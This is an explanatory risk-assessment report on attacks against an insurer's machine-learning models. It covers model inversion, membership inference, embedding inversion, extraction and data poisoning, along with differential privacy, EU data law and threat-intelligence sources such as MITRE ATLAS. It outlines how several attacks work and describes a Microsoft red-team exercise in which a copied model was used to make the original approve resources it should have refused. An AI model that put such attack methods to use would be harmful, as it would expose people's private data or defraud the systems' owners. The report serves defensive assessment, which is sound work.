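According to Vassilev and colleagues in NIST's taxonomy, model inversion reconstructs representatives of a class, which resemble the training images. Its main limit, they write, is that it cannot directly reconstruct the training records. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018), which reproduced the face attack, describes the result as roughly the average of the examples that share a label.

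The harm from model inversion depends on what each label stands for. Model A, the insurer's fraud classifier, has two labels, so inverting it would give an attacker a typical fraudulent claim or a typical honest one. That might help a fraudster write a better claim, but it wouldn't expose a customer. If each label is a person, inversion can expose that person, because the average of the examples is a picture of them.

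Stronger attackers can sometimes get past the limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that recovers an actual training record if the attacker already knows all the others. Other attacks recover records from the parameters of certain neural classifiers. An outsider who can only send queries has neither the rest of the training data nor the parameters.

### Leaks that reports confuse with inversion

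An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a face, a document or some other input. Several of the attacks below have little in common except that the victim loses information.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion from a label | A typical input for that label | A face resembling an enrolled person |
| Model inversion from known attributes | A missing fact about somebody | A claimant's undisclosed illness |
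| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Whether somebody's photograph helped train Model B |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole dataset | The share of claims that staff marked as fraud |
| Training-data extraction | Records that a generative model has memorised | A support ticket that Model C repeats |
| Embedding inversion | The input behind an embedding | A document rebuilt from Model C's search index |
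| Model extraction | The model's parameters, or a working imitation | A copy of Model A to practise on |

Sources use different names for the same attack. Vassilev and colleagues call the warfarin type "attribute inference", while Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) treat it as one kind of model inversion. Mehnaz and colleagues studied attackers who know a person's non-sensitive attributes and can query a classifier, which is probably the closest research setting to Model A. An analyst should file a report by what the attacker learned and what they needed to know beforehand, rather than by the attack's name.

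Membership inference can harm someone just by revealing that their record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion usually doesn't reveal whether a particular person was in the data, according to *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021). Property inference may expose a business secret without identifying any customer.

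Model extraction first exposes the developer's work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can't copy a model exactly through queries alone, but can build one that performs similarly. They add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because someone with the model's parameters can run attacks that outsiders can't.

For Model C, the insurer's assistant, training-data extraction is the more direct danger, because it exploits the same memorisation that Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on. A search index may also hold an embedding for every file in the shared folder, including files that no model ever trained on, and a stolen index could leak those documents through embedding inversion. Zhou and colleagues describe one such method, Vec2Text, which guesses the text behind an embedding, embeds the guess, compares the two embeddings and repeatedly corrects the guess.

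### What each level of access allows

Zhou and colleagues sort attacks by what the model returns. The table follows their account of attacks on image models. A diffusion model is a newer type of image generator, and a substitute model is one the attacker trains to imitate the target.

| Access | How the attacker searches | Recent development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Looks for the point where the label changes, or trains a substitute on the returned labels | A 2024 attack trains a diffusion model on labels from the target | Query limits, and errors in the substitute |
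| Confidence scores | Keeps the candidates that score best | SMILE (2025) starts from a substitute and needs fewer queries | Rounded or noisy scores, query limits |
| Embeddings | Looks for a face whose embedding matches | DiffMI (2026) uses a ready-made diffusion model, with no training for the particular target | Getting hold of an embedding or similarity score |
| Full weights | Calculates how to improve each candidate | AlignMI (2025) averages that calculation over altered versions of the picture | Getting a copy of the model |

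Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for recent model inversion attacks, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that many of those successes are false. An attack usually counts as successful if a second model, trained on the same private photographs, also returns the target's name for the reconstructed picture. But both models can return that name for a picture that doesn't look like the person.

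To measure the problem, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that failed to show the target and gave them to the second model. In one test, the attacker had full access to a ResNet-18 classifier trained on FaceScrub, a face dataset. One checking model accepted 89% of the failures and another accepted 74%. For a different attack, on a VGG-16 classifier trained on the CelebA dataset, the acceptance rate was 98%. The same checking models accepted fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people submitted under randomly chosen names.

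These percentages are shares of the failed pictures, not the share of reported successes that are false. Suppose an attack makes 100 pictures and 40 of them resemble the target. If a checking model accepts those 40 and 89% of the other 60, the reported success rate would be 93%.

Ho and colleagues reassessed 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset with a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and found high false-positive rates throughout. That model could also make mistakes, but the control test with ordinary photographs doesn't depend only on its new scores. The gap between 89% and 1% is hard to explain if the reconstructions are just poor likenesses. An impact estimate that assumes nine in ten faces would leak is probably too high.

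### What the attacker could infer without the model

A sceptic could say that the warfarin attack revealed a biological fact. People with certain genetic variants need lower doses, so a model trained only on other people's data would support the same inference about a new patient.

The results mostly support this. The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. So perhaps 3 of the 22 points it gained over guessing came from the patient's own record being in the data. The difference persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the patients in 100 other ways.

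To separate the two effects, the tester compares an attacker who has the background facts and the model with a baseline attacker who has only the facts. Guessing the most common variant is a weak baseline, because age, weight and especially race may help predict the variant. A stronger baseline would be a predictor trained on public data about other people. The tester should also run the attack on people who weren't in the training data. If it works equally well on them, removing a customer's record wouldn't have protected that customer.

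The result can still be harmful. An attacker may learn a previously unknown correlation from a published model, and that correlation may expose even people who never gave the company any data. The register should describe this as a harm from releasing the model, not as a leak of training records.

### Measuring exposure

For reconstructed faces, the insurer could show reviewers each reconstruction beside ten photographs, one of which shows the target. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so if reviewers pick the right person 60% of the time, the reconstructions reveal something about identity. The insurer can run this test before and after it changes the login and compare the results. It should also include reconstructions made without access to Model B, as a baseline.

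Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One common attack relies on the fact that training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from. The attacker calculates the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. A more elaborate attack, LiRA, trains additional models with and without particular records to learn how the scores differ, then applies a statistical test to the target model's score.

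An attack that is right 51% of the time overall can still identify a few people as members of the training set with near certainty. Testers therefore report the attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly names).

Suppose someone obtains a copy of Model B's network and two million photographs from social media. All 20,000 enrolled people appear among them, so 1% of the candidates are members. The attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 1,000 enrolled people and wrongly flags 1,980 others, so about 34% of the people it flags are members. That is well above the 1% a random pick would give, but the attacker would still be wrong about most of the people flagged.

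If half of the candidates were members, 98% of the people the same attack named would be members. The insurer can't learn much from a report that gives the attack's precision without the share of members in the test.

Tests at such low false-positive rates also need many non-members. With 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% means one false positive, and a second would double the rate. The insurer would want at least tens of thousands of photographs of people who never enrolled.

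### Coarser outputs, query limits and filters

The cheapest control is to return less information. Customers logging in need to know whether the login accepted them, not that their score was 0.87. Zhou and colleagues say that score-based attacks all become less effective when the developer truncates or perturbs the scores or limits the rate of queries. Removing the score makes inversion harder but doesn't rule it out, because label-only attacks remain possible.

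Query limits have to apply across accounts as well as to each one. If Model B allows 20 queries per account per day, an attack that needs 100,000 queries would take almost 14 years on one account. But an attacker who trains a substitute model can spread the queries across many accounts, and 20,000 accounts would allow 400,000 queries a day. The insurer also needs limits for each device and network, and an alarm on the total number of queries.

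Output filtering suits generative models such as Model C but does nothing for Model B, which returns no text. The insurer could compare Model C's answers with the 100,000 support tickets and block any long passage that matches. This would stop exact copies but might miss a paraphrase that still reveals a customer's address.

Avoiding overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, reduces some leaks, but it isn't enough because inversion also works better on a model that has learned its task well. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) found that the face attack worked as soon as a model generalised well enough.

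Some defences train the model so that its outputs or internal features depend less on the details of its inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) disputes that this reduced dependency is what protects training data. The rest of its title credits "adversarially non-robust features", which are patterns that help a model make predictions but that small changes to the input can disturb. If that is right, a model could resist inversion partly because it is easy to fool. That would be a poor trade for a login system, so the insurer should test both how well the model resists inversion and how easily it can be fooled before adopting such a defence.

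### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. The usual method adds random noise during training. A training procedure *K* has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Someone who sees the result can therefore raise their odds that a record was in the data by at most a factor of e^ε. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 50% belief has odds of 1. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.72, or a probability of 73%.

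| ε | Largest belief from a 50% start | Largest belief from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

A differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8 does not, by itself, prevent an attacker from becoming almost certain whether a particular record was in the training data. Real attacks may be much less successful than this limit, which covers every possible attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations often choose large values of ε to keep accuracy, and that the 2020 US Census used 19.61. An auditor can check a trained model by planting artificial records in its training data and trying to detect them.

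Under the same definition, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. An attack that finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a ratio of 50, which is impossible if ε is below about 3.9. If a supplier claims ε = 1 and a large, well-run test gives that result, the claim is wrong. Many practical systems use a weaker version of the definition with a second parameter, δ, which allows a small probability of failure, so these figures don't apply to them exactly.

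In the warfarin study, no value of ε that Fredrikson and colleagues tested gave both useful privacy and acceptable treatment. At ε of 1 or less, the attack no longer worked better on training patients than on others, but at 5 or more, the difference returned. They then simulated clinical trials with the private models and found that at ε of 5 or less, the risk of death or other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard fixed dosing.

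The result comes from 2014 methods applied to a few thousand records, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for a modern system with millions. Larger datasets generally make the noise less harmful. The insurer would have to retrain Model A at several values of ε and measure how much fraud it misses at each.

Model B is a harder case. Suppose each person enrols with ten photographs and the developer guarantees ε = 1 for each one. For the whole person, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10, which is almost no protection. The guarantee also covers only the training, so it wouldn't protect the embeddings if the login stores one for every customer. Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction either, and studies that Vassilev and colleagues cite found that it failed to stop property inference.

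### Model B's threat model

Assume that Model B learned partly from the enrolment photographs and stores one embedding per person, which it compares with the photograph from each login attempt. An attacker could then be in one of several positions:

| Attacker | Access | What they might get |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with an account name | A score for each photograph | A face that the login accepts, perhaps resembling the customer |
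| The same outsider after the insurer removes the score | Accept or reject | The same, with more queries or a substitute model |
| Someone who copies the database | Stored embeddings | Likenesses of many customers, if they can also run or imitate the network |
| Dishonest supplier or employee | Weights and embeddings | The same, without any login attempts |

The outsider's reason for attacking matters more than the technique. Someone who knows a customer's name can often find a better photograph online than inversion would produce, so the privacy harm depends on what inversion adds. It adds more when the customer has no public photographs or the attacker has only an account number.

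A picture that fools the model without resembling the customer counts as a failure in privacy research, but it could still help an attacker get into the account. The pictures in Ho and colleagues' tests also fooled separately trained models, so one made using a substitute model might work on the real login. It would still have to get past the camera and any check that a live person is present. The insurer should treat this as a separate integrity scenario, since the harm would be fraud on the account rather than exposure of a face.

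Removing the score and limiting attempts seem worth doing first, because they reduce the outsider's chances in either scenario and don't require retraining. They don't help against someone who copies the files, so the insurer also has to restrict access to the embeddings and encrypt them.

### When a model counts as personal data

For an insurer in the European Union, the cost of losing a model depends partly on whether the model legally counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case (Opinion 28/2024).

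A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Results from inversion and membership tests can be part of the evidence, so a new attack might weaken a conclusion the insurer reached two years ago.

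Model B would have trouble meeting these conditions because its purpose is to recognise particular people. In any case, its stored embeddings are biometric data, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data. Model A might qualify as anonymous, but Model C wouldn't if it repeats customers' tickets.

If a model is personal data, stealing its files is a data breach even if the thief never inverts it. The insurer would usually have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Customers' deletion requests could extend to the model, and a regulator that found the training unlawful could order the insurer to erase the model. The impact estimate should then include the cost of retraining the model and of operating without it in the meantime.

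In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. The answer depends partly on whether the recipient could reasonably identify anyone. The case didn't concern AI models, but by similar reasoning, the same file might be personal data for the insurer and not for a supplier.

### Evidence of attacks, in reports and in the insurer's logs

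There seems to be no well-documented public case of a criminal inverting a company's deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues include a section each on real-world evasion and poisoning attacks, but none on real-world privacy attacks against predictive models. Researchers ran the warfarin and face experiments above on models and data they had chosen.

This is only weak evidence that nobody tries. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can invert it on their own computer without the victim seeing anything. Perhaps few people bother, because the original photographs are easier to steal. Either way, the insurer shouldn't record inversion as something that happens to companies like it. A label such as MITRE ATLAS's "demonstrated" would be more accurate than "realized".

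A useful report says what the model returned to the attacker, how many queries the attack took, and what the attacker already knew. It should say whether the result was a recognisable person, a training record or only a high score from another model. For membership inference, it should give the false positive and false negative rates and the share of candidates that were in the training data. The insurer also needs to know whether the attack worked on people outside the training data.

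Its own logs might show an attempt earlier than any report. These signs follow from how the attacks work, and the insurer would have to check how often honest customers produce them:

- One account receives hundreds of photographs that differ only slightly, with the score creeping upwards.
- Attempts on one account keep landing just above and just below the point of acceptance.
- One source submits ordinary faces to many accounts and rarely does anything after a successful login.
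- Attempts continue after the login has accepted a photograph, when a customer would normally stop.

To find these patterns, the insurer needs to log the time, account, source and score of each attempt, and a compact fingerprint of the picture, with similar pictures getting similar fingerprints. It can still log scores after it stops returning them. Keeping every photograph would make investigation easier but would also create another collection of faces that someone could steal.

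## Which intelligence sources cover machine-learning systems, and what they miss

The insurer's logs record only what people do to its own models. To learn about attacks elsewhere, the insurer can use general software security sources, a few sources that cover AI, and research papers.

Among the general sources, the CVE list gives each publicly reported software flaw a number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as a severity score and the affected versions. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), the flaws that attackers have used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates which flaws attackers will use next. Among the AI-specific sources, MITRE ATLAS describes attack techniques, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in models, and the AI Incident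 Database (AIID) collects harmful events.

| Source | What it reports | Speed | Evidence | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE and NVD | Flaws in named software | Days to months after discovery | A finder's or vendor's report | Machine-readable records |
| KEV | Flaws that attackers have used | After CISA has evidence of an attack | Observed exploitation | Machine-readable list |
| EPSS | The chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days | Daily | A statistical model of past exploitation | Machine-readable scores |
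| Sector sharing groups | Attacks on members | Hours to weeks | Members' own accounts | STIX, email, calls |
| Agency and vendor reports | Campaigns and trends | Often yearly | Investigations and customer data | Prose, sometimes with indicators |
| ATLAS | Techniques against AI systems | Monthly | Research, exercises and real attacks | YAML and STIX |
| AVID | Weaknesses in models | Irregular | Contributors' submissions | Structured entries |
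| AIID | Harms and near-harms | Depends on when somebody reports them | Mostly press reports | Searchable entries |
| Research papers | New attacks and defences | Often years before any known attack | Experiments | Prose, sometimes with code |

### Software flaws

Machine-learning systems run on ordinary software, which the general sources cover fairly well. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, examined 854 machine-learning code repositories for known vulnerabilities. TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook were among those with the most. The most common flaws were denial of service, which lets an attacker crash or stall a program, and buffer overflow, a memory error. Some of the most severe flaws came from components the repositories depended on, such as pickle, a Python format for saved objects that can run hidden code when someone opens a file.

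If Model C, the insurer's assistant, uses one of these libraries, someone can check the version number in a CVE entry against the company's inventory within minutes. KEV also sometimes lists flaws in AI tools. In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents.

A poisoned dataset rarely gets a CVE number because a CVE entry describes a flaw in a particular product, so that everyone who runs the product can look for a fix. Model A, the fraud classifier, exists only at the insurer, so if a fraud ring poisons it, no vendor can issue a patch. The insurer has to find the false claims and retrain the model.

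Model inversion fits the CVE list even less well. An entry needs a specific weakness in a specific product, but Model B, the face login, may leak faces simply because it has learned to recognise them.

One exception is xz, a widely used compression tool. Somebody planted a backdoor in it in 2024, and the affected versions received a CVE number. A backdoor in a named version of a public model could probably get one too, but somebody would have to find it first, and scanners for backdoored models are still experimental.

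A problem without a CVE number can't appear in KEV or have an EPSS score. KEV also requires evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The insurer could therefore find no warning in any of the three sources while a fraud ring is poisoning Model A.

EPSS scores cover the next 30 days, so they also need conversion before they go into an annual register. Suppose a flaw in Model C's software has a score of 2%. If that chance stayed constant and each 30-day period were independent, the chance over a year would be 1 − 0.98^(365/30), or about 22%. This is the chance that attackers use the flaw against anyone, so the insurer still has to judge whether they would reach its own servers.

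### Sharing groups and threat reports

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members report attacks to each other in confidence. Insurers can join the one for financial services, FS-ISAC. An ISAC could be the first to hear that a criminal group is attacking face logins at several companies, but its coverage depends on members noticing an attack and choosing to report it.

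For Model A, the insurer might learn more from an insurance-fraud bureau. Those bureaus look for rings that file related claims at several companies, which is how someone would poison a fraud model. A fraud investigator may therefore see the attack without knowing that it affects a model. MITRE, the US non-profit behind ATLAS, also publishes a Fight Fraud Framework that describes how fraudsters operate. The insurer should make sure whoever reads these reports talks to Model A's owner.

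Reports from government agencies and large vendors are useful for understanding attackers, but many cover attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of Anthropic's investigations into criminals and other attackers who used AI. Some of the results went into Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The investigations provide evidence from real attackers, which is scarce, but most of it belongs in the insurer's general security register.

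In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA and several allied agencies published joint guidance on AI data security. It describes how poisoned data could enter a training set and how to reduce the risk. It doesn't include figures on how often attacks happen, so the insurer could use it to choose controls but not to estimate the likelihood of an attack.

Reports of real attacks on "AI systems" often concern the software around a model. In her NIST talk *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) presented recent malicious attacks, including some on the computing workloads that host AI systems, which she distinguished from the model itself. An analyst who counts such a case as evidence of poisoning would raise the rating of the wrong entry in the risk register.

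### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is the most useful source for this register because it covers attacks on models directly and labels the evidence for each technique. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, some with narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes defences, which it calls mitigations, and case studies that show how people combined techniques against a particular system.

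Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers everything from sending queries to holding a full copy of the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training an imitation of the target to practise on.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. By July, mitigation IDs had reached at least AML.M0035. ATLAS is now released monthly, so the insurer should record which release it used.

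#### What the maturity labels mean

Since September 2025, each technique has had one of three maturity labels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise (an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

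These are the labels in the July 2026 release for the attacks that concern the insurer:

| Technique | Identifier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0018 | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (sub-technique) | AML.T0018.000 | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (sub-technique) | AML.T0018.002 | Realized |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | AML.T0024 | Realized |
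| Infer Training Data Membership (sub-technique) | AML.T0024.000 | Feasible |
| Invert AI Model (sub-technique) | AML.T0024.001 | Feasible |
| Extract AI Model (sub-technique) | AML.T0024.002 | Realized |

Inversion has the lowest label, "feasible", which fits the lack of any well-documented criminal case. "Demonstrated" would overstate the evidence, because it requires a red team exercise or a realistic system, and the warfarin and face experiments involved neither. The insurer should therefore enter inversion of Model B as "feasible".

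A parent technique seems to take the label of the sub-technique with the strongest evidence. Exfiltration through a model's query interface is labelled "realized", presumably because attackers have extracted models, but its sub-techniques for inversion and membership inference are only "feasible". An analyst who looks up only the parent would overstate the evidence for inversion by two levels. An analyst could make the same mistake with Model C, because Manipulate AI Model is "realized" but its sub-technique for poisoned parameters is only "demonstrated".

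The two poisoning techniques also overlap, because MITRE's description of Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data. The same attack could therefore be recorded under either identifier. Training Data Poisoning is the better match for Model A, since the attacker would only supply claims. Poison AI Model better fits a backdoor in the base model the insurer downloaded for Model C, because somebody else would have changed the parameters before delivery.

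A label describes a technique regardless of the system it is used on, and one real incident is enough to label the technique "realized". The case studies include Tay, the Twitter chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, but that incident doesn't show how often insurers' fraud models are attacked in a year. The label is most useful for checking wording, so that nobody describes a laboratory result as a real attack.

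The insurer can't count all 57 ATLAS case studies as crimes, because at least one was a company testing its own security. Some sources present ATLAS as a collection of real attacks, and CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", but one of its own examples is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's own systems. The team queried an internal model until it could build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs that the model handled badly, and got the original to approve computing resources it should have refused.

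#### Machine-readable data, and its gaps

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured YAML file and in STIX, the format that threat intelligence software reads. The insurer can import the catalogue, link register entries to technique identifiers and filter techniques by type of system. For example, it can drop techniques that apply only to AI agents when it reviews Model B. The filter won't narrow the search for poisoning or inversion, since both apply to predictive, generative and agentic AI.

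The data describes methods, however, and contains little that software could search for in the insurer's systems. D3FEND, a separate MITRE catalogue, connects attack techniques with the files, logs and other artifacts that defenders can observe. Its entry for poisoning, *Poison Training Data*, has no artifacts yet. This reflects a real difficulty, because a poisoned insurance claim looks like a legitimate one.

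ATLAS also has limited coverage of inversion. Its description covers an attacker who uses confidence scores from a query interface, but omits attacks that use only the final label and attacks by someone who has stolen the embeddings. If the insurer relied on this description alone, it might remove Model B's score and close the entry too early.

ATLAS is organised by technique, so it offers little help in identifying who would carry out an attack. By contrast, the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), includes 182 attacker groups, so an analyst defending the insurer's network can look up which groups use a given technique. For a poisoned fraud model, the analyst has to infer the likely attacker from what the insurer knows about fraud.

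#### The shift towards agents

Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns AI agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies from a programme with 16 companies, five of them banks.

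The same programme produced a faster kind of report for new incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) introduced an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The analysts mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several kinds of attack.

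This will help if the insurer lets Model C take actions, such as issuing refunds, but it does little for Models A and B. Poisoning of a fraud classifier doesn't necessarily become more likely in a year when ATLAS adds dozens of techniques, so the size of the catalogue shouldn't influence the estimate.

### Databases of AI weaknesses and incidents

AVID is the nearest equivalent to the CVE list for models. Volunteers and researchers submit weaknesses, and each gets an identifier. Its taxonomy includes categories for both data poisoning and model inversion. But when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the public site for their March 2026 paper, they found only 40 vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports of concrete cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

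AVID can be slow to record problems. One of its 2025 reports describes a language model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the film came from, which somebody had pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. The report is also about bias and involves no attacker. Krawczyk and colleagues consider AVID promising but in need of more contributors. For now, the absence of an AVID entry for a model is hardly evidence that the model is sound.

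AIID is much larger, with 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. It covers any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian or a face-recognition error that led to a wrongful arrest. It also includes deliberate attacks, and Tidjon and Khomh took 60 of their 89 attack scenarios from it in 2022.

Nearly every AIID entry has a title, a description, a date, the company that used the system and the people harmed. Fields for the sector, the type of harm and the technical cause are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. Most reports have only the basic details, so if the insurer filters for poisoning, it will miss cases that nobody labelled. It would do better to search the descriptions for phrases such as "fake reviews" or "coordinated users" and read the results.

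AIID is also more likely to include events that became public. People are more likely to notice and report on a chatbot that insults customers than a fraud model that approves a few extra claims, and model inversion is even harder to notice.

Analysts should also check where published totals come from. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks, in which 35.2% targeted data. The analysis used a dataset with ATLAS in its name, but ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so most of the 500 attacks must have come from somewhere else. Until someone establishes what the dataset counted, analysts can't use 35.2% as the share of real attacks that involve poisoning.

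### Research papers

Papers are often the earliest source and the only one with detailed measurements. Researchers published the warfarin inversion attack in 2014, and in July 2026 MITRE still labelled inversion only as feasible. As far as the public record shows, criminals haven't carried out the attack, and anyone who read the paper had those twelve years to prepare for it.

Research papers are good evidence of what an attack requires, but not of whether anyone will attempt it. Researchers choose attacks that are new and measurable, while a criminal has no reason to care about novelty and may prefer to bribe an employee. Other sources also repeat published research, so the insurer may see the same experiment in a vendor's report, a news story and a catalogue entry. An analyst should trace each account back to the original paper so that the experiment is counted only once.

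### How much ordinary feeds miss

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), by Li, Dunn and colleagues, measured how well threat intelligence feeds perform on the network attacks they were built for. It compared the volume, overlap, delay, accuracy and coverage of 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses and eight of malware file hashes, from public and commercial sources. Most feeds had little in common, even when they claimed to track the same kind of activity. To check coverage, the researchers compared the feeds with scanning traffic that reached a large block of unused internet addresses. Together, the feeds on scanning included no more than a few percent of the scanners.

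Paid feeds don't seem to solve the problem. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors reported the same indicator, one was about a month behind the other on average.

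Low overlap between two vendors' lists suggests that many indicators appear on neither. Suppose each vendor lists 1,000 indicators for a group, and 30 appear on both lists. If each list were a random sample of everything the group used, the total would be about 1,000 × 1,000 / 30, or 33,000. Together the lists contain 1,970 indicators, about 6% of that total. Real vendors watch different customers and regions, so their lists aren't random samples and the true total could be much smaller. Still, a company that subscribes to both shouldn't assume it sees most of the group's activity.

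Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence and who cared less about coverage than about saving analysts' time. So a short list of relevant reports can be worth buying even if it is incomplete.

Neither study measured intelligence about attacks on models, so their percentages don't apply to these attacks. Coverage is probably no better for poisoning, because victims may not know it happened and there is often no address or file to share. Krawczyk and colleagues found very few documented cases even of malicious model files, which do have hashes. The insurer shouldn't lower a likelihood because its feeds have reported little, or pay for a second general feed in the hope of learning more about Model A.

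### Schemes for sharing reports about AI

Several new schemes might fill some of these gaps. On 4 August 2026, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), backed by over 120 technology organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and others would analyse them together. The exchange might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and guidance.

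Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the magazine that such a channel is needed because failures by AI agents often leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes them now. The same applies to poisoning. If an insurer caught 300 false claims before they changed its model, its competitors could use that information, but the insurer would have no obvious place to report it.

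SAFE was still a proposal in August, with an open request for help developing it. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to learn from incidents involving agents, so reports about fraud classifiers may be rare.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The centre could plausibly handle reports of data poisoning, but the insurer should find out whether it can join and what the centre accepts before listing the centre as a source.

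The government set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 to handle the surge in reports of software flaws now that AI models have become good at finding them. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the companies that need them. It doesn't replace existing channels for reporting flaws or active incidents. The insurer might hear sooner through Gold Eagle about a flaw in the library that runs Model C, but the clearinghouse wasn't designed to handle poisoned claims or leaked faces.

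#### Liability and confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to report attacks on their machine-learning systems. An insurer that reports a poisoned fraud-detection model admits that it may have paid false claims and refused honest ones. Customers could sue, and a regulator could ask why nobody noticed. The details might also help other fraud rings. The false claims are the most useful evidence, but they may contain personal data about real people whose names the fraudsters used.

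SAFE's draft addresses some of this with confidential reporting, a focus on learning rather than blame, and governance that no single vendor controls. But it would leave existing legal duties in place, including any duty to report a data breach to a regulator.

US law has offered more protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, and also covers antitrust concerns, confidentiality and regulatory enforcement. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a company would need to check that it is still in force before relying on it. Mondaq's article suggests contract terms as a possible substitute. Even with the act in force, a batch of false insurance claims may not count as cyber threat information, and the act wouldn't settle an insurer's duties in Europe.

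The insurer can avoid part of the problem by leaving out claimants' names, which other companies don't need. Those companies need to know that a ring filed about 100 claims a week, that the claims concentrated on one type of damage and one region, that the target was a classifier retrained every week, and how investigators noticed. Lawyers may still object, but a report with only these details is much easier to approve than a copy of the data.

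### Matching facts to sources

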